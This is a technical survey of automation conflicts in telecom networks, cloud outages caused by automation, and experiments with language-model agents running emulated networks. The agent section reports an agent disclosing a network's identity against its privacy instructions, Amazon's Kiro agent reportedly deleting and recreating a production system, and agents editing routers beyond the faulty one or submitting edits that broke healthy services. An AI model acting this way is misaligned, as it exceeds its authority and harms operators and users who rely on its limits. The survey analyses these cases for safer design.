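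Recent work tries to discover the links that the tables lack. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a method that learns from network data how applications, parameters and measures interact, rebuilds the graph, and searches it for patterns that indicate each kind of conflict. The method could run as an rApp that alerts the operator or writes policies to resolve the conflict. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* describes GRAPHICA, which uses a neural network on such graphs to predict all three kinds of conflict and identify the xApp at fault, even when the training data contain few examples of some kinds.

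A learned graph can miss links that the data don't reveal, and it can contain false ones. If an rApp switches cells off every night, when customers also use less data, the graph may wrongly show the switch-off as the cause of the lower traffic. Another recent workflow in the 2026 overview tries candidate actions on an emulated network before the live one, so it also depends on the accuracy of the emulation.

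### Coordination, delegation and escalation in the standards

ETSI's zero-touch group deals with closed loops in general, of which xApps and rApps are examples. ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021) places coordination at four points:

- Before the loops start, the coordinator identifies which of them interact and aligns their goals.
- Before an action, it compares the loops' plans, which list the equipment concerned and the scheduled time, and selects the best combination.
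- During execution, it can disable an action or let the loop with the higher priority go first.
- Afterwards, it looks for unwanted effects, works out which action caused them and determines how to undo the damage.

ETSI left most of the capabilities for the last two points to future versions, but the specification does define delegation and escalation. In delegation, a superior loop gives a subordinate one a goal and limits within which it may act alone. In escalation, the subordinate loop reports a problem that it can't solve. In the earlier hospital example, the radio network's loop would receive the target of 5 milliseconds by delegation. If it couldn't get below 7 milliseconds, it would escalate, and the superior loop could try to reduce the delay elsewhere. ETSI requires loops to log their actions and allows for people to approve or reject them. It intended *Closed-Loop Automation;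 Part 3* (2023) as a study of advanced topics such as learning, with recommendations for later standards.

3GPP's specification TS 28.567 goes into more detail about conflicts. ETSI published it in October 2025 as ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025). It has four main types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One loop switches off a cell whose load another loop is measuring |
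| Trigger time | Energy saving starts after handover optimisation has taken its measurements, and makes them obsolete |
| Action | Two loops set the same handover offset to different values |
| Metric value | One loop tilts an antenna to reduce interference, which worsens the handovers that another loop is optimising |

Action conflicts correspond roughly to O-RAN's direct conflicts, and metric-value conflicts to its indirect ones. 3GPP also separates conflicts by timing. Two actions are concurrent if the second comes before the effect of the first has appeared. If the second comes after that, the loops may keep undoing each other's changes.

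A coordinator avoids, detects or resolves these conflicts. 3GPP recommends that loops coordinate through it, because direct coordination could require too many messages. It also recommends that loops carry out their own actions, because central execution would concentrate too much responsibility in one place. Under a correction proposed at 3GPP, a loop registers the parts of the network it measures and changes, which triggers a check for overlaps. The coordinator may be a machine-learning model. The requirements for conflict handling all use "should", which marks a recommendation in 3GPP's documents.

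Under TS 28.567, the operator sets a confidence threshold from 0 to 10, and a loop escalates any decision with a confidence score below it. Suppliers decide how a loop computes this score, and a wrong decision with a high enough score won't be escalated. In 3GPP's examples, loops escalate to another loop, the coordinator or a machine-learning function, so an escalation may never reach a person.

Loops should also make small changes when the effect is unclear. Before a large change, a loop can report its plan, expected benefit and confidence to the coordinator, which can refuse. If the loop has consistently made good large decisions, the coordinator can tell it that it no longer needs to coordinate. This removes a safeguard on the basis of past results, which may come from ordinary days and may not predict how well the loop will handle an unusual event such as a stadium evacuation.

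3GPP acknowledges that a control loop's actions may reach further than predicted. In its example, a loop changes cell A and is expected to affect A, B, C and D, but E and F are affected too. To deal with this, the acting loop sends the other loops the time its action will take to show an effect, and the affected loops then rate the impact from 0 to 10. The acting loop can undo the change or remove that action from its options. An operator can also ask for a change to be revoked. Because the ratings come after the change, this process can limit an implicit conflict but can't prevent its first occurrence.

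### What can be proved, and what limits can add

Direct conflicts are the easiest to rule out. Each developer lists the parameters that its application sets, and a program can check that no two lists overlap for the same cells. The result is exact if the lists are complete and the controllers block any request outside them. A check for indirect conflicts covers only the links recorded in a graph, so it passes if the graph contains no path between two applications, even if an unrecorded link exists.

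Implicit conflicts are hard to prove because they arise from relationships that no forwarding table or configuration file records, such as how a radio signal reflects off a building or how a learned xApp responds to an unfamiliar crowd.

More testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If 3,000 independent test decisions produce no serious conflict, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. An xApp that decides every 250 milliseconds makes 345,600 decisions a day, so a 0.1% rate would mean about 346 serious conflicts daily. That estimate holds only if the live network resembles the tests. Ten cells with five possible load levels each have almost ten million load combinations, and a supplier's update to its model makes the old profile obsolete.

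Runtime limits offer a narrower guarantee that doesn't depend on how the applications behave. Suppose the speed xApp and the energy xApp alternate every 250 milliseconds, with the first requesting 40 blocks and the second requesting 5. Without limits, the setting swings by 35 blocks. If the controller starts at 25 and allows a change of at most 2 blocks per decision, the setting moves between 25 and 27. The controller can also enforce a minimum of 15 blocks for broadband users. These rules limit the number of blocks but don't guarantee the speed, which also depends on the signal. They also slow down useful changes. Raising the setting from 15 to 40 blocks during a real surge takes 13 decisions, or just over three seconds.

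A limit works only if every request passes through it. The faster controller and the system that contains the slower one reach the base station through different interfaces, so a limit in the faster controller doesn't cover changes from the other system. A limit inside the base station would be safer.

A fallback controller is a simple, well-tested program that takes over when performance falls too low. For example, if speeds stay below a minimum for ten seconds, it could ignore all the applications and assign 25 blocks. It doesn't need to know which application caused the problem, so it can help with implicit conflicts too. But it reacts only to problems it was set up to measure, and it has to control every parameter involved. If an rApp has switched off a neighbouring cell, restoring the number of blocks won't turn that cell back on.

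The fallback controller also needs a rule for handing control back to the xApps. If they resume as soon as speeds recover, the same conflict can start again, and the network could keep switching between the xApps and the fallback. An operator could require an engineer to approve the restart, since that decision, unlike the xApps' control decisions, can wait for a person.

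## The AWS outage of October 2025 and other failures of automation

Most of the evidence on Open RAN conflicts comes from emulated or simulated networks. Cloud companies have run comparable automation on live networks for years, and Amazon, Google and Facebook have each described an outage in which automation or one of its safeguards failed. The most detailed account is of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, lasted fourteen and a half hours and affected most services in AWS's Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular.

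### How the endpoint lost its addresses

The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database service on which many customers and other AWS services depend. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the Internet's address book. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and two kinds of program keep them current:

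- The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan. For each endpoint (a name that programs can look up), the plan lists the load balancers to use and the weight of each.
- The DNS Enactors apply the plans. Three of them work independently in separate parts of the region, so that one can carry on if another fails.

An Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the previously applied plan, and works through the endpoints. It updates each endpoint in a single transaction, which prevents a mixture of two plans. If another Enactor is updating the same endpoint, it tries again later. When it finishes, it deletes plans much older than its own.

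That night, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan on the regional endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then gets stuck on other endpoints | | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Applies plan 150 to every endpoint | 150 |
| 3 | Reaches the regional endpoint and writes plan 110 | Starts the clean-up | 110 |
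| 4 | | Deletes old plans, including 110 | none |

The result of the check in step 1 was correct at the time but out of date by step 3, and the slow Enactor didn't check again. Deleting plan 110 removed every address from the endpoint, and programs that tried to connect to DynamoDB in the region immediately began to fail.

Normally the next plan would have replaced the empty record. But the clean-up had deleted the plan in use, and AWS reports that this left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan. AWS doesn't explain the inconsistency further. Having three Enactors protected DynamoDB against the failure of one, but not against a flaw that stopped all three.

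Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and had to repair the records by hand, restoring all of them by 2:25 a.m. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as the old DNS records cached on their computers expired.

### The invariant and where to check it

AWS states no invariant, but one follows from the sequence of events: every endpoint in service must always have at least one working address.

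The timing of the check matters as much as the rule. Checking each plan when the Planner writes it would not have helped, because plans 110 and 150 could both have been good. A check made when an Enactor starts work can go stale, as this one did. The endpoint became empty when the clean-up deleted the plan, so the gate has to check that deletion, at the very end of the "act" step of the closed loop. The check and the deletion also have to be in the same transaction. Otherwise the clean-up could confirm that plan 110 is not in use, the slow Enactor could then write plan 110 to the endpoint, and the deletion would still empty the record.

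With this gate, DynamoDB would have kept running on plan 110. Some load balancers in an old plan might have gone out of service, so a few connections might have failed, but the Enactors would still have had an active plan to replace.

A second rule, that no write may replace a newer plan with an older one, would have stopped the sequence at step 3. The Enactors already made this check, and the rule would repeat it at each write. The rule against empty endpoints covers more cases, because it would also catch a Planner that produced an empty plan. However, a single load balancer would satisfy that rule and then fail under the traffic, so an operator would probably also want a minimum capacity, like the one Statesman enforces.

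A central checker like Statesman's would have conflicted with AWS's design, which split the system into independent programs so that it would keep working when parts failed. A rule enforced at the DNS records would have fit that design, since all the Enactors already have to write there. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before switching them on again.

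### Health checks that withdrew healthy capacity

The outage continued after DynamoDB was repaired. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes. The renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work, restarted the machines that managed the leases, and restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m. By then a backlog of network settings had built up, and new virtual machines started without a working network connection.

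This disrupted another automatic system, AWS's Network Load Balancer service, which tests its own machines and the customers' servers behind them and removes any that fail from DNS. It was now testing machines whose network settings hadn't arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed. The repeated switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, which takes the capacity in one zone, a separate part of the region, out of service.

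Suppose an application runs in three zones, each of which can carry half of the peak load. If a failover removes one zone, the other two have just enough capacity for the peak load. If it removes two, half of the requests at peak fail. Each removal would be sensible if the zone were really broken, and a gate that checked only whether the zone had failed its health check would approve both.

AWS announced a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Like the cap on resource blocks per decision in an Open RAN controller, it applies whether or not the measurements are right. In the example, a limit of one zone would keep all requests served. But if two zones really do fail, the load balancer keeps sending some requests to machines that are down.

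During the outage, engineers had to limit the automatic failover themselves. Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m., and monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy capacity back, and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m.

In a smaller failure that night, AWS's customer support site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours because its safeguard didn't cover the fault that occurred. AWS had designed the site to bypass the system that holds account data if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data instead.

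### Google in 2019 and Facebook in 2021

Google's outage of 2 June 2019 began with software that automates maintenance in its data centres. Google runs the control plane of its network as ordinary jobs (programs that its cluster software can stop, move and restart). Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to two settings and a bug. One setting told the cluster software to stop the control jobs during maintenance, and the other made their clusters eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the maintenance software stop several clusters at once, even in different places.

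At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, maintenance started at one site, but the software stopped control jobs at several. Google's network can "fail static", which means it runs for a while without its control plane, using the last tables it received. After a few minutes this period ended, and the routes between the affected sites disappeared. Four cloud regions became unreachable, and a fifth lost up to a third of its packets. Data Center Frontier reports that YouTube's views fell by 10% worldwide.

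Google Cloud called both settings "normally-benign", and either might well have passed a check on its own. Checking the result against an invariant, that control jobs may stop at only one site at a time, would have caught the combination. Google promised to enforce such a rule in two places. The maintenance software would stay off until it could no longer stop jobs at several sites together, and the cluster software that receives its requests would reject any that tried to do so, "regardless of origin". The second check would work even if the first had a bug or another program sent the request.

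On 4 October 2021, a command run during routine maintenance took down all the connections in Facebook's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity. A tool that audits such commands should have stopped it, but a bug let it through.

Facebook has not described the bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the details of the command, the tool and the bug are uncertain, and the company declined to add to its account. The remedy depends on the kind of bug. If the tool crashed and the approval system treated the lack of a response as approval, the system should refuse any command that the tool hasn't explicitly approved. If the tool misjudged what the command would do, only a second check built on a different model of the network could have caught the error. An operator can look for either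 kind of bug by regularly sending the approval system commands that it must refuse, using a digital twin rather than the live network.

A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit at smaller sites around the world, and each site stops announcing its DNS addresses to the Internet if it can't reach the data centres. When one site loses its connection, this sends users to another. With the whole backbone down, every site stopped announcing its addresses at once, and nobody could look up Facebook's names even though the DNS servers still worked. As with AWS's load balancers, each site reacted correctly to what it measured, but no rule limited how many could stop at the same time.

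### Outages in 2026 and the role of AI agents

A series of large outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI agents had caused any of them. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that companies and officials played the idea down and mostly blamed faulty updates, misconfigurations and technical errors. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States on 13 November, and its administrator later blamed a contractor's technician, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

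Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and involved automation but, by the company's account, no AI. Exchange Online, its email service, was down for almost 24 hours. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes a defect in an update to gateway servers, which connect users to the services. The update had gone through a staged rollout and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect, which was worse on newer machines, because they mostly used older ones with fewer processor cores.

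According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), an automated system then moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the gateways that also served Exchange. About 14% of capacity was already offline. As servers stopped responding, the software shifted their connections to the remaining ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 servers running at 80% of capacity, taking 14 offline would push the other 86 to 93%, and losing seven more would push the rest past 100%. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had failed. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate pools of gateway capacity.

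These denials come from the organisations responsible, and outside experts in the Los Angeles Times called for proper investigations. One security executive suspected a shared cause, possibly AI, but offered no evidence. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI may have contributed indirectly, by finding security flaws so fast that organisations have to patch many systems at once. None of this shows that a change made by an AI agent took down a network.

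An earlier outage involved an AI agent, but not a network. In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region in China. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the system. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Both explanations can be true, because an agent that works with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can. For this reason, Cui and colleagues want each agent to have its own identity and narrower permissions.

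### Undoing a change when the network is down

A rollback needs a record of the earlier state, a connection to the devices, and devices that respond. Google didn't have the record because the affected sites had lost their configuration data when the control jobs stopped. Engineers identified the cause and halted the maintenance software at 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the outage began, but they then had to rebuild the data and send it out again, and full service didn't return until 4:10 p.m. Google Cloud expected that saving the configuration at each site would make recovery about ten times faster.

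Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate "out-of-band" network kept for emergencies, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their repair tools. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. Data Center Dynamics puts the outage at seven hours and reports that employees were locked out of their offices. A self-reverting commit might have helped, because its timer runs on the router and needs no connection. But it would have helped only if the command was the kind of change that such a commit covers.

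At Microsoft, the servers themselves had stopped responding, so removing the faulty code was not enough. Engineers took the servers out of service in groups, restarted them, applied the patch and restarted them again.

Emergency access is a security risk because an attacker could use any route that lets an engineer bypass the normal controls. Facebook judged that stronger daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. Safeguards against bad changes can also block correct ones. During Google's outage, the control software for private connections entered a fail-safe state in three regions to protect existing connections from incorrect changes, and engineers had to intervene before it worked normally again.

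Restoring everything at once can cause a second failure, as AWS found with its leases. Power use at some of Facebook's data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems. Its engineers brought services back gradually, which they had practised in "storm" drills that take a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. AWS said it would build tests of lease recovery.

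An AI agent that repairs networks would face the same obstacles. If it connects through the network it manages, a failure like Facebook's would cut it off too, and unlike an engineer, it couldn't travel to the data centre. Its language model may also run on someone else's cloud. Microsoft's outage affected both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), so an operator that relies on a remote model needs a way to restore the network without it.

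## Language-model agents put in charge of test networks

Researchers are testing language-model agents on emulated networks, where mistakes don't disconnect real users. Aether's agents only test changes that someone else wrote, but the agents in these experiments diagnose faults and type the commands themselves. A single success rate can mix up whether the agent reached its goal, whether it broke anything else, and whether it stayed within its authority. Suppose an agent at the four-site company has to restore West's connection to the data centre. If it deletes the filter that protects the payroll servers, it may reach the goal but break an invariant. If it edits South's router when the operator assigned it only West's, it has exceeded its authority, even if the network works perfectly.

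### One agent for each organisation

Pereira and colleagues built a small version of the Knowledge Plane, the 2003 proposal for software agents that cooperate across company boundaries. Each machine in their emulated network was administered by its own agent. An agent could run any command on its machine and send messages in plain English to its immediate neighbours, but it could not see the rest of the network. The messages used a separate channel, so the agents could still communicate during a network fault. Each prompt briefly stated the organisation's goals and policies but didn't mention that the researchers had planted a fault.

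The team ran five scenarios with four models:

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.2 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall blocks a website | found | found | found | found |
| Outdated DNS record | found | found | found | mistaken for a routing fault |
| Overloaded web server | found | found | mistaken for an attack | not found |
| False route announcement | refused | refused | refused | accepted |
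| Choosing the cheaper supplier | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded at first | failed |

In the first three scenarios, a student can't open the website of the ACM, a computing society. When the university's firewall was at fault, the student's agent reproduced the problem and passed it on to the university's agent, which found the rule responsible. With GLM, the university's agent wrote that firewall changes needed an administrator's approval, so it reported the rule and proposed a fix. When the university's Internet provider was returning an old address for the site, the provider's agent classed the correction as sensitive and referred it to its administrators.

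A stream of harmless but slow requests from a network called EveLink overloaded the ACM's server. When the ACM's agent ran on Opus, it told the student that the service was degraded and withheld EveLink's identity, as its instructions required. When it ran on GLM, it mistook the requests for an attack. It was not allowed to change the firewall, so it broke its privacy instructions by publicly naming EveLink and asking the Internet provider for help. EveLink stopped, but the student's report still blamed it for the outage. The agent had dealt with the cause of the overload without changing the firewall, so an evaluation that checked only those two things would have missed the disclosure.

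The fourth scenario recreates a 2022 attack on users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency. A small hosting company announced that it could reach a block of Amazon's addresses, which drew users to a fake copy of the site. The announcement passed the routing system's automatic origin checks, and Qwen accepted it on that basis. The other models looked further and found that the registry entries behind the announcement were unverified, that a small company was unlikely to have a direct connection to Amazon, and that Amazon's agent denied having authorised it. Accounts of the attack have been public since 2022, so they may have been in the models' training data, and a new attack might fool the models more easily.

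In the last scenario, an Internet provider's agent had to minimise the cost of sending traffic through two suppliers. One charged $1 per megabit per second. The other was faster and charged $5, but its bill ignored the busiest 10% of samples in each 30-day period, which is 72 hours. A provider that uses the expensive supplier for two hours a day, or 60 hours in the period, therefore pays it nothing. The Opus and GPT agents used this allowance by sending only the daily peaks through the expensive supplier. When traffic stayed high for days, they returned to the cheap supplier within a day or two to save the remaining allowance. GLM started well but later decided, wrongly, to use the cheap supplier permanently. The agents made these routing changes without approval from a person or a check by a program.

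The paper describes how each model behaved but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably Opus or GPT would do the same again. Pereira and colleagues also give several reasons not to deploy such agents yet:

- Giving every organisation on the Internet access to a large model would cost too much and respond too slowly.
- Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will behave predictably or resist an attacker who hides instructions in a message.
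- A diagnosis may require an organisation to disclose private information, and the agent has to judge how much to disclose and to whom.
- Networks compete with each other, so another network's agent may withhold information or lie. Researchers have few benchmarks for negotiation between agents that don't trust each other.

They do see one advantage to using agents in networks. An agent in a router needs far fewer abilities than one that writes software, so an operator could restrict it more tightly. Their own agents, however, had full control of their machines.

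### How often agents finish the job

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) measured agents' success rates on small emulated networks. Its five tasks, two of which involve finding a fault, range from connecting four routers with a simple protocol to setting up a company's links to two Internet providers. An agent could use up to 100 turns and 30 minutes, and software then checked whether the network had the required properties. Each model made 75 attempts.

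| Model | Successful runs | Runs with a "meltdown" | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its attempts at the basic task, 13% at the intermediate level and 17% at the expert level. The intermediate tasks use OSPF, a protocol whose set-up steps depend on each other, so an early addressing mistake spoils the later steps. The paper reports 25 repetitions per task, but 75 attempts at five tasks is 15 per task, which also fits GPT-5's percentages.

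An agent has a "meltdown" when it shows any of five warning signs, such as repeating one command four times in a row, issuing three destructive commands within a span of five, or submitting a very poor result. GPT-5 had the most meltdowns, partly because it kept trying. Llama often gave up before it could get into a loop, so its lower rate doesn't show that it is safer.

The benchmark's overall score is harder to interpret. It averages the share of required properties that hold, whether the network still works after the same commands run again, and the share of commands that were valid. An agent that only read the network's state, using valid commands, and achieved nothing would score 0.33. Three of the four models averaged less than that, and the fourth, GPT-5, averaged 0.51.

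The success rate and the score don't measure harm to other services, because the test networks ran no other services. They also don't measure whether the agents stayed within their authority, since the agents were free to issue any command.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to newer models. For their EvidenceNet study, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on the NetAgentBench platform, but they used six tasks of their own, so their results can't be compared directly with those in the table. A later benchmark, *NetConfArena* (2026), has agents use the manufacturers' own command languages and hides its test cases from the agents.

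### Repairs that cause new faults

Agents working on a live network can break things that were working. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) measures this damage separately. Its benchmark, Cornetto, contains 231 broken networks based on the layouts of real ones, with 20 to 754 routers each. For each network, a program writes a correct configuration and then introduces one to eight faults, such as a wrong identifier for a neighbouring network or a rule changed from "permit" to "deny". The average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults change 0.44% of the lines on average.

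Batfish computes the properties of the correct network, such as which routers can reach which addresses, and these become the tests for a repair. If a repair restores F broken properties, leaves U broken and breaks R that were healthy, then

fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

For example, if 100 properties are broken and a repair restores 80 but breaks 25 others, the fix score is 80/125, or 64%, and the regression rate is 25/125, or 20%. A repair counts as a full success only if it restores every broken property without breaking any others.

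The researchers gave nine models a single prompt containing the faulty configuration, the network's layout and the broken properties. GPT-5.2 had the best average fix score, 57.8%, but its regression rate was higher than that of Claude 4.5 Opus (8.6% against 3.5%). Claude 4.5 Opus had a fix score of 44.2% and fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2 (24.3% against 25.5%).

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, then turned four models into agents and ran them on the same 231 networks. The agents could read one router's file at a time, edit a working copy and undo their edits. In some versions they could also call Batfish to see what they had fixed or broken. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

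| Set-up | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Agent without Batfish, 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with Batfish, 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with Batfish, 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Access to Batfish reduced the damage but also the number of repairs, perhaps because the agent became more cautious. Some damage remained because agents could submit changes without passing Batfish's checks. The prompt told them to verify every edit before submitting, but no program enforced this, and when an agent ran out of steps, the system submitted whatever it had. On a network with 1,500 broken properties, which is about average, a regression rate of 1.3% means about 20 newly broken ones.

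Rejecting every repair with R above zero would bring the regression rate to zero in this benchmark, because the agents' verifier and the final scoring use the same calculation. It would also reject partial repairs that do more good than harm. An operator would need to know which properties the network should have, whereas the benchmark derived them from the correct configuration. The benchmark also tests each network only with all its links working. Asadli and colleagues suggest screening edits against known invariants and having people approve high-risk changes.

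The other three models were GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. The smaller ones gained most from the tools, with fix scores up to seven times higher than with a single prompt. The stronger models from the earlier study, such as GPT-5.2, were not tested as agents. GPT-5.2 scored higher with a single prompt than GPT-5 mini did with tools, so it could make a much better agent.

### What programs enforce and what prompts request

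An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, while a program that handles every command can make it impossible. The experiments mix the two:

| System | Enforced by programs | Left to the model and its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Plane agents | Commands run only on the agent's own machine | Asking administrators before a firewall change, keeping private details private |
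| Repair agents | A limit on the number of steps, and edits only to a working copy | Verifying before submission, undoing harmful edits |
| EvidenceNet | Which router an agent may change, and what evidence proves success | Planning the change and choosing which routers need it |

GLM broke a rule that existed only in its prompt when it disclosed EveLink's name. A program could have blocked that name in outgoing messages, but writing one that recognises every private detail in free text would be much harder.

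EvidenceNet, described earlier, allows its agents one round of repairs when their joint change fails. To test this, Zhang and colleagues planted one of three faults in a single router, such as a route filter attached in the wrong place. All nine runs without repair failed, and all nine with one round succeeded. However, the agents sent configuration commands to all three routers every time, not just the faulty one. Each agent stayed within its authority and the required properties held at the end, so the unnecessary changes wouldn't show up in any of the three measures. On a live network, each unnecessary change could interrupt traffic. The researchers propose that the system first identify the faulty router and then authorise only specific operations on it.

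EvidenceNet's verdict can also be wrong, because the system collects its observations one after another rather than at a single moment and assumes that routers report their state accurately. A wrong verdict could do serious harm if the operator removes a backup path as soon as the system marks the work complete.

Other designs restrict the model's output. In *MeshAgent*, Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues argue that training a model for network management takes large amounts of high-quality data for each task, and that this data can't cover the variety of real requests. Their system extracts invariants specific to the field to make the model's answers more precise. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work with networks through different kinds of interface, lists MeshAgent among existing benchmarks, with three applications in which queries in a special-purpose language run on a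 graph of the network.

An invariant for a graph of a network might be that every link joins two existing devices. If the invariant appears only in the prompt, the model can still write a query that deletes a switch and leaves its links behind. A program that tests the graph after each query can reject every such result. The queries change only the graph, so no one loses a connection until someone applies the result to real devices.

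Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, put a formal contract between the language model and the radio network. Their system handles a request such as "decrease downlink throughput by 20%" for one slice of a cell as follows:

1. A small language model extracts the details of the request.
2. A larger language model compares them with the conversation and sends errors back for correction.
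3. The system writes a contract based on TM Forum's intent interface. It names the cell and slice, the goal, the target value and the control method.
4. An rApp converts the percentage into megabits per second and checks the cell's past performance to see whether the target is achievable.
5. If it is, xApps adjust the slice's share of resource blocks to hold the target.

Programs carry out steps 4 and 5 and can reject an impossible target. The contract names an existing control method, so the model doesn't have to invent commands. But steps 1 and 2 depend on prompts. If both models misread 20% as 10%, the contract will be valid and the target probably achievable, so the rApp will accept it. Bimo and colleagues describe their safety guarantees as deterministic, which fits the rApp's check better than the models' reading of the request.

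The second model still helped. In a test with 500 requests, the contract system made one error, compared with 16 for a baseline that sent one model's output directly to the network. The baseline used the same large model that checks the details in step 2. Some of the baseline's errors were valid policies with the wrong meaning, so a format check would have passed them.

This test measures whether the system interpreted the request correctly but doesn't measure the change's other effects. The team also ran the whole system on a simulated campus network. When a second request arrived for another slice, the xApp replaced the first policy with the new one, so the first slice apparently lost its control loop. In another run, the block shares stayed at their last values after the policy stopped, and the slice's throughput began to swing widely. An operator who withdraws a request would therefore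 have to restore the earlier settings separately.

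## Telecom operators' programmes for agentic AI since 2024

Telecom operators give agents much less freedom on live networks than researchers do on emulated ones. NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, suppliers and research institutes, reports in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) that most operators are at Level 2 or 3 of TM Forum's autonomy scale. They aim for Level 4, where the system decides without a person, but most of their agents still advise engineers.

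### Telefónica

Telefónica started its Autonomous Network Journey programme in 2021. It aims for an average autonomy level of 3.75 by 2028 and Level 4 in Spain, Brazil and Germany by 2030. The company's technology chief, Cayetano Carbajo Martin, says in RCR Wireless News' *Telefónica targets AI-era monetization with automation push, transport overhaul* (2026) that Telefónica made this commitment to shareholders and analysts.

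Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) reports that the company scores its own progress across six parts of the network, such as mobile access and the core, and four processes: planning, testing, deployment and operations. Telefónica combines the scores into a weighted average. If it scored all 24 pairings and weighted them equally, it could reach an average of 3.75 with 21 pairings at Level 4 and three at Level 2. Even at that average, engineers might still decide on every repair in the mobile access network.

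Telefónica had twelve Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025, which it calls "fully operational". It defines these as systems that can act autonomously on an intention a person has given them. Judging by the short descriptions in TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026), seven change the network or prepare changes to it. Two of these create capacity, two find and fix faults, and three deal with software updates or configuration. The other five plan investments, simulate the network or help to diagnose faults. A mistake by one of these five could waste money or time but wouldn't disconnect anyone unless somebody acted on it.

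Two of the twelve use NetCheck, a tool Telefónica runs on its Spanish IP network for "error-free software changes" and for configuration. NetCheck seems to be a check that changes must pass before they take effect, but it is unclear from the list whether it computes packet paths, as Batfish does, or checks only the format of commands. The list also includes no method for returning to the old software after a bad update.

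The German subsidiary, O2 Telefónica, has built a language-model assistant called the Network Operations Agent (NOA). RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026) reports that NOA analyses network data, suggests diagnostic steps and points to solutions that worked in earlier cases. Engineers decide what to do with the advice. The company wants software to process a growing share of fault tickets automatically, and by 2030 it expects people to deal only with complex or unusual problems.

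O2 Telefónica also says that software which adjusts network resources to demand has cut electricity costs in its antenna network by about 10%. Those costs also depend on the price of electricity. A rule-based function that switches cells off at night could produce savings of this kind too, so the figure is not evidence about language-model agents.

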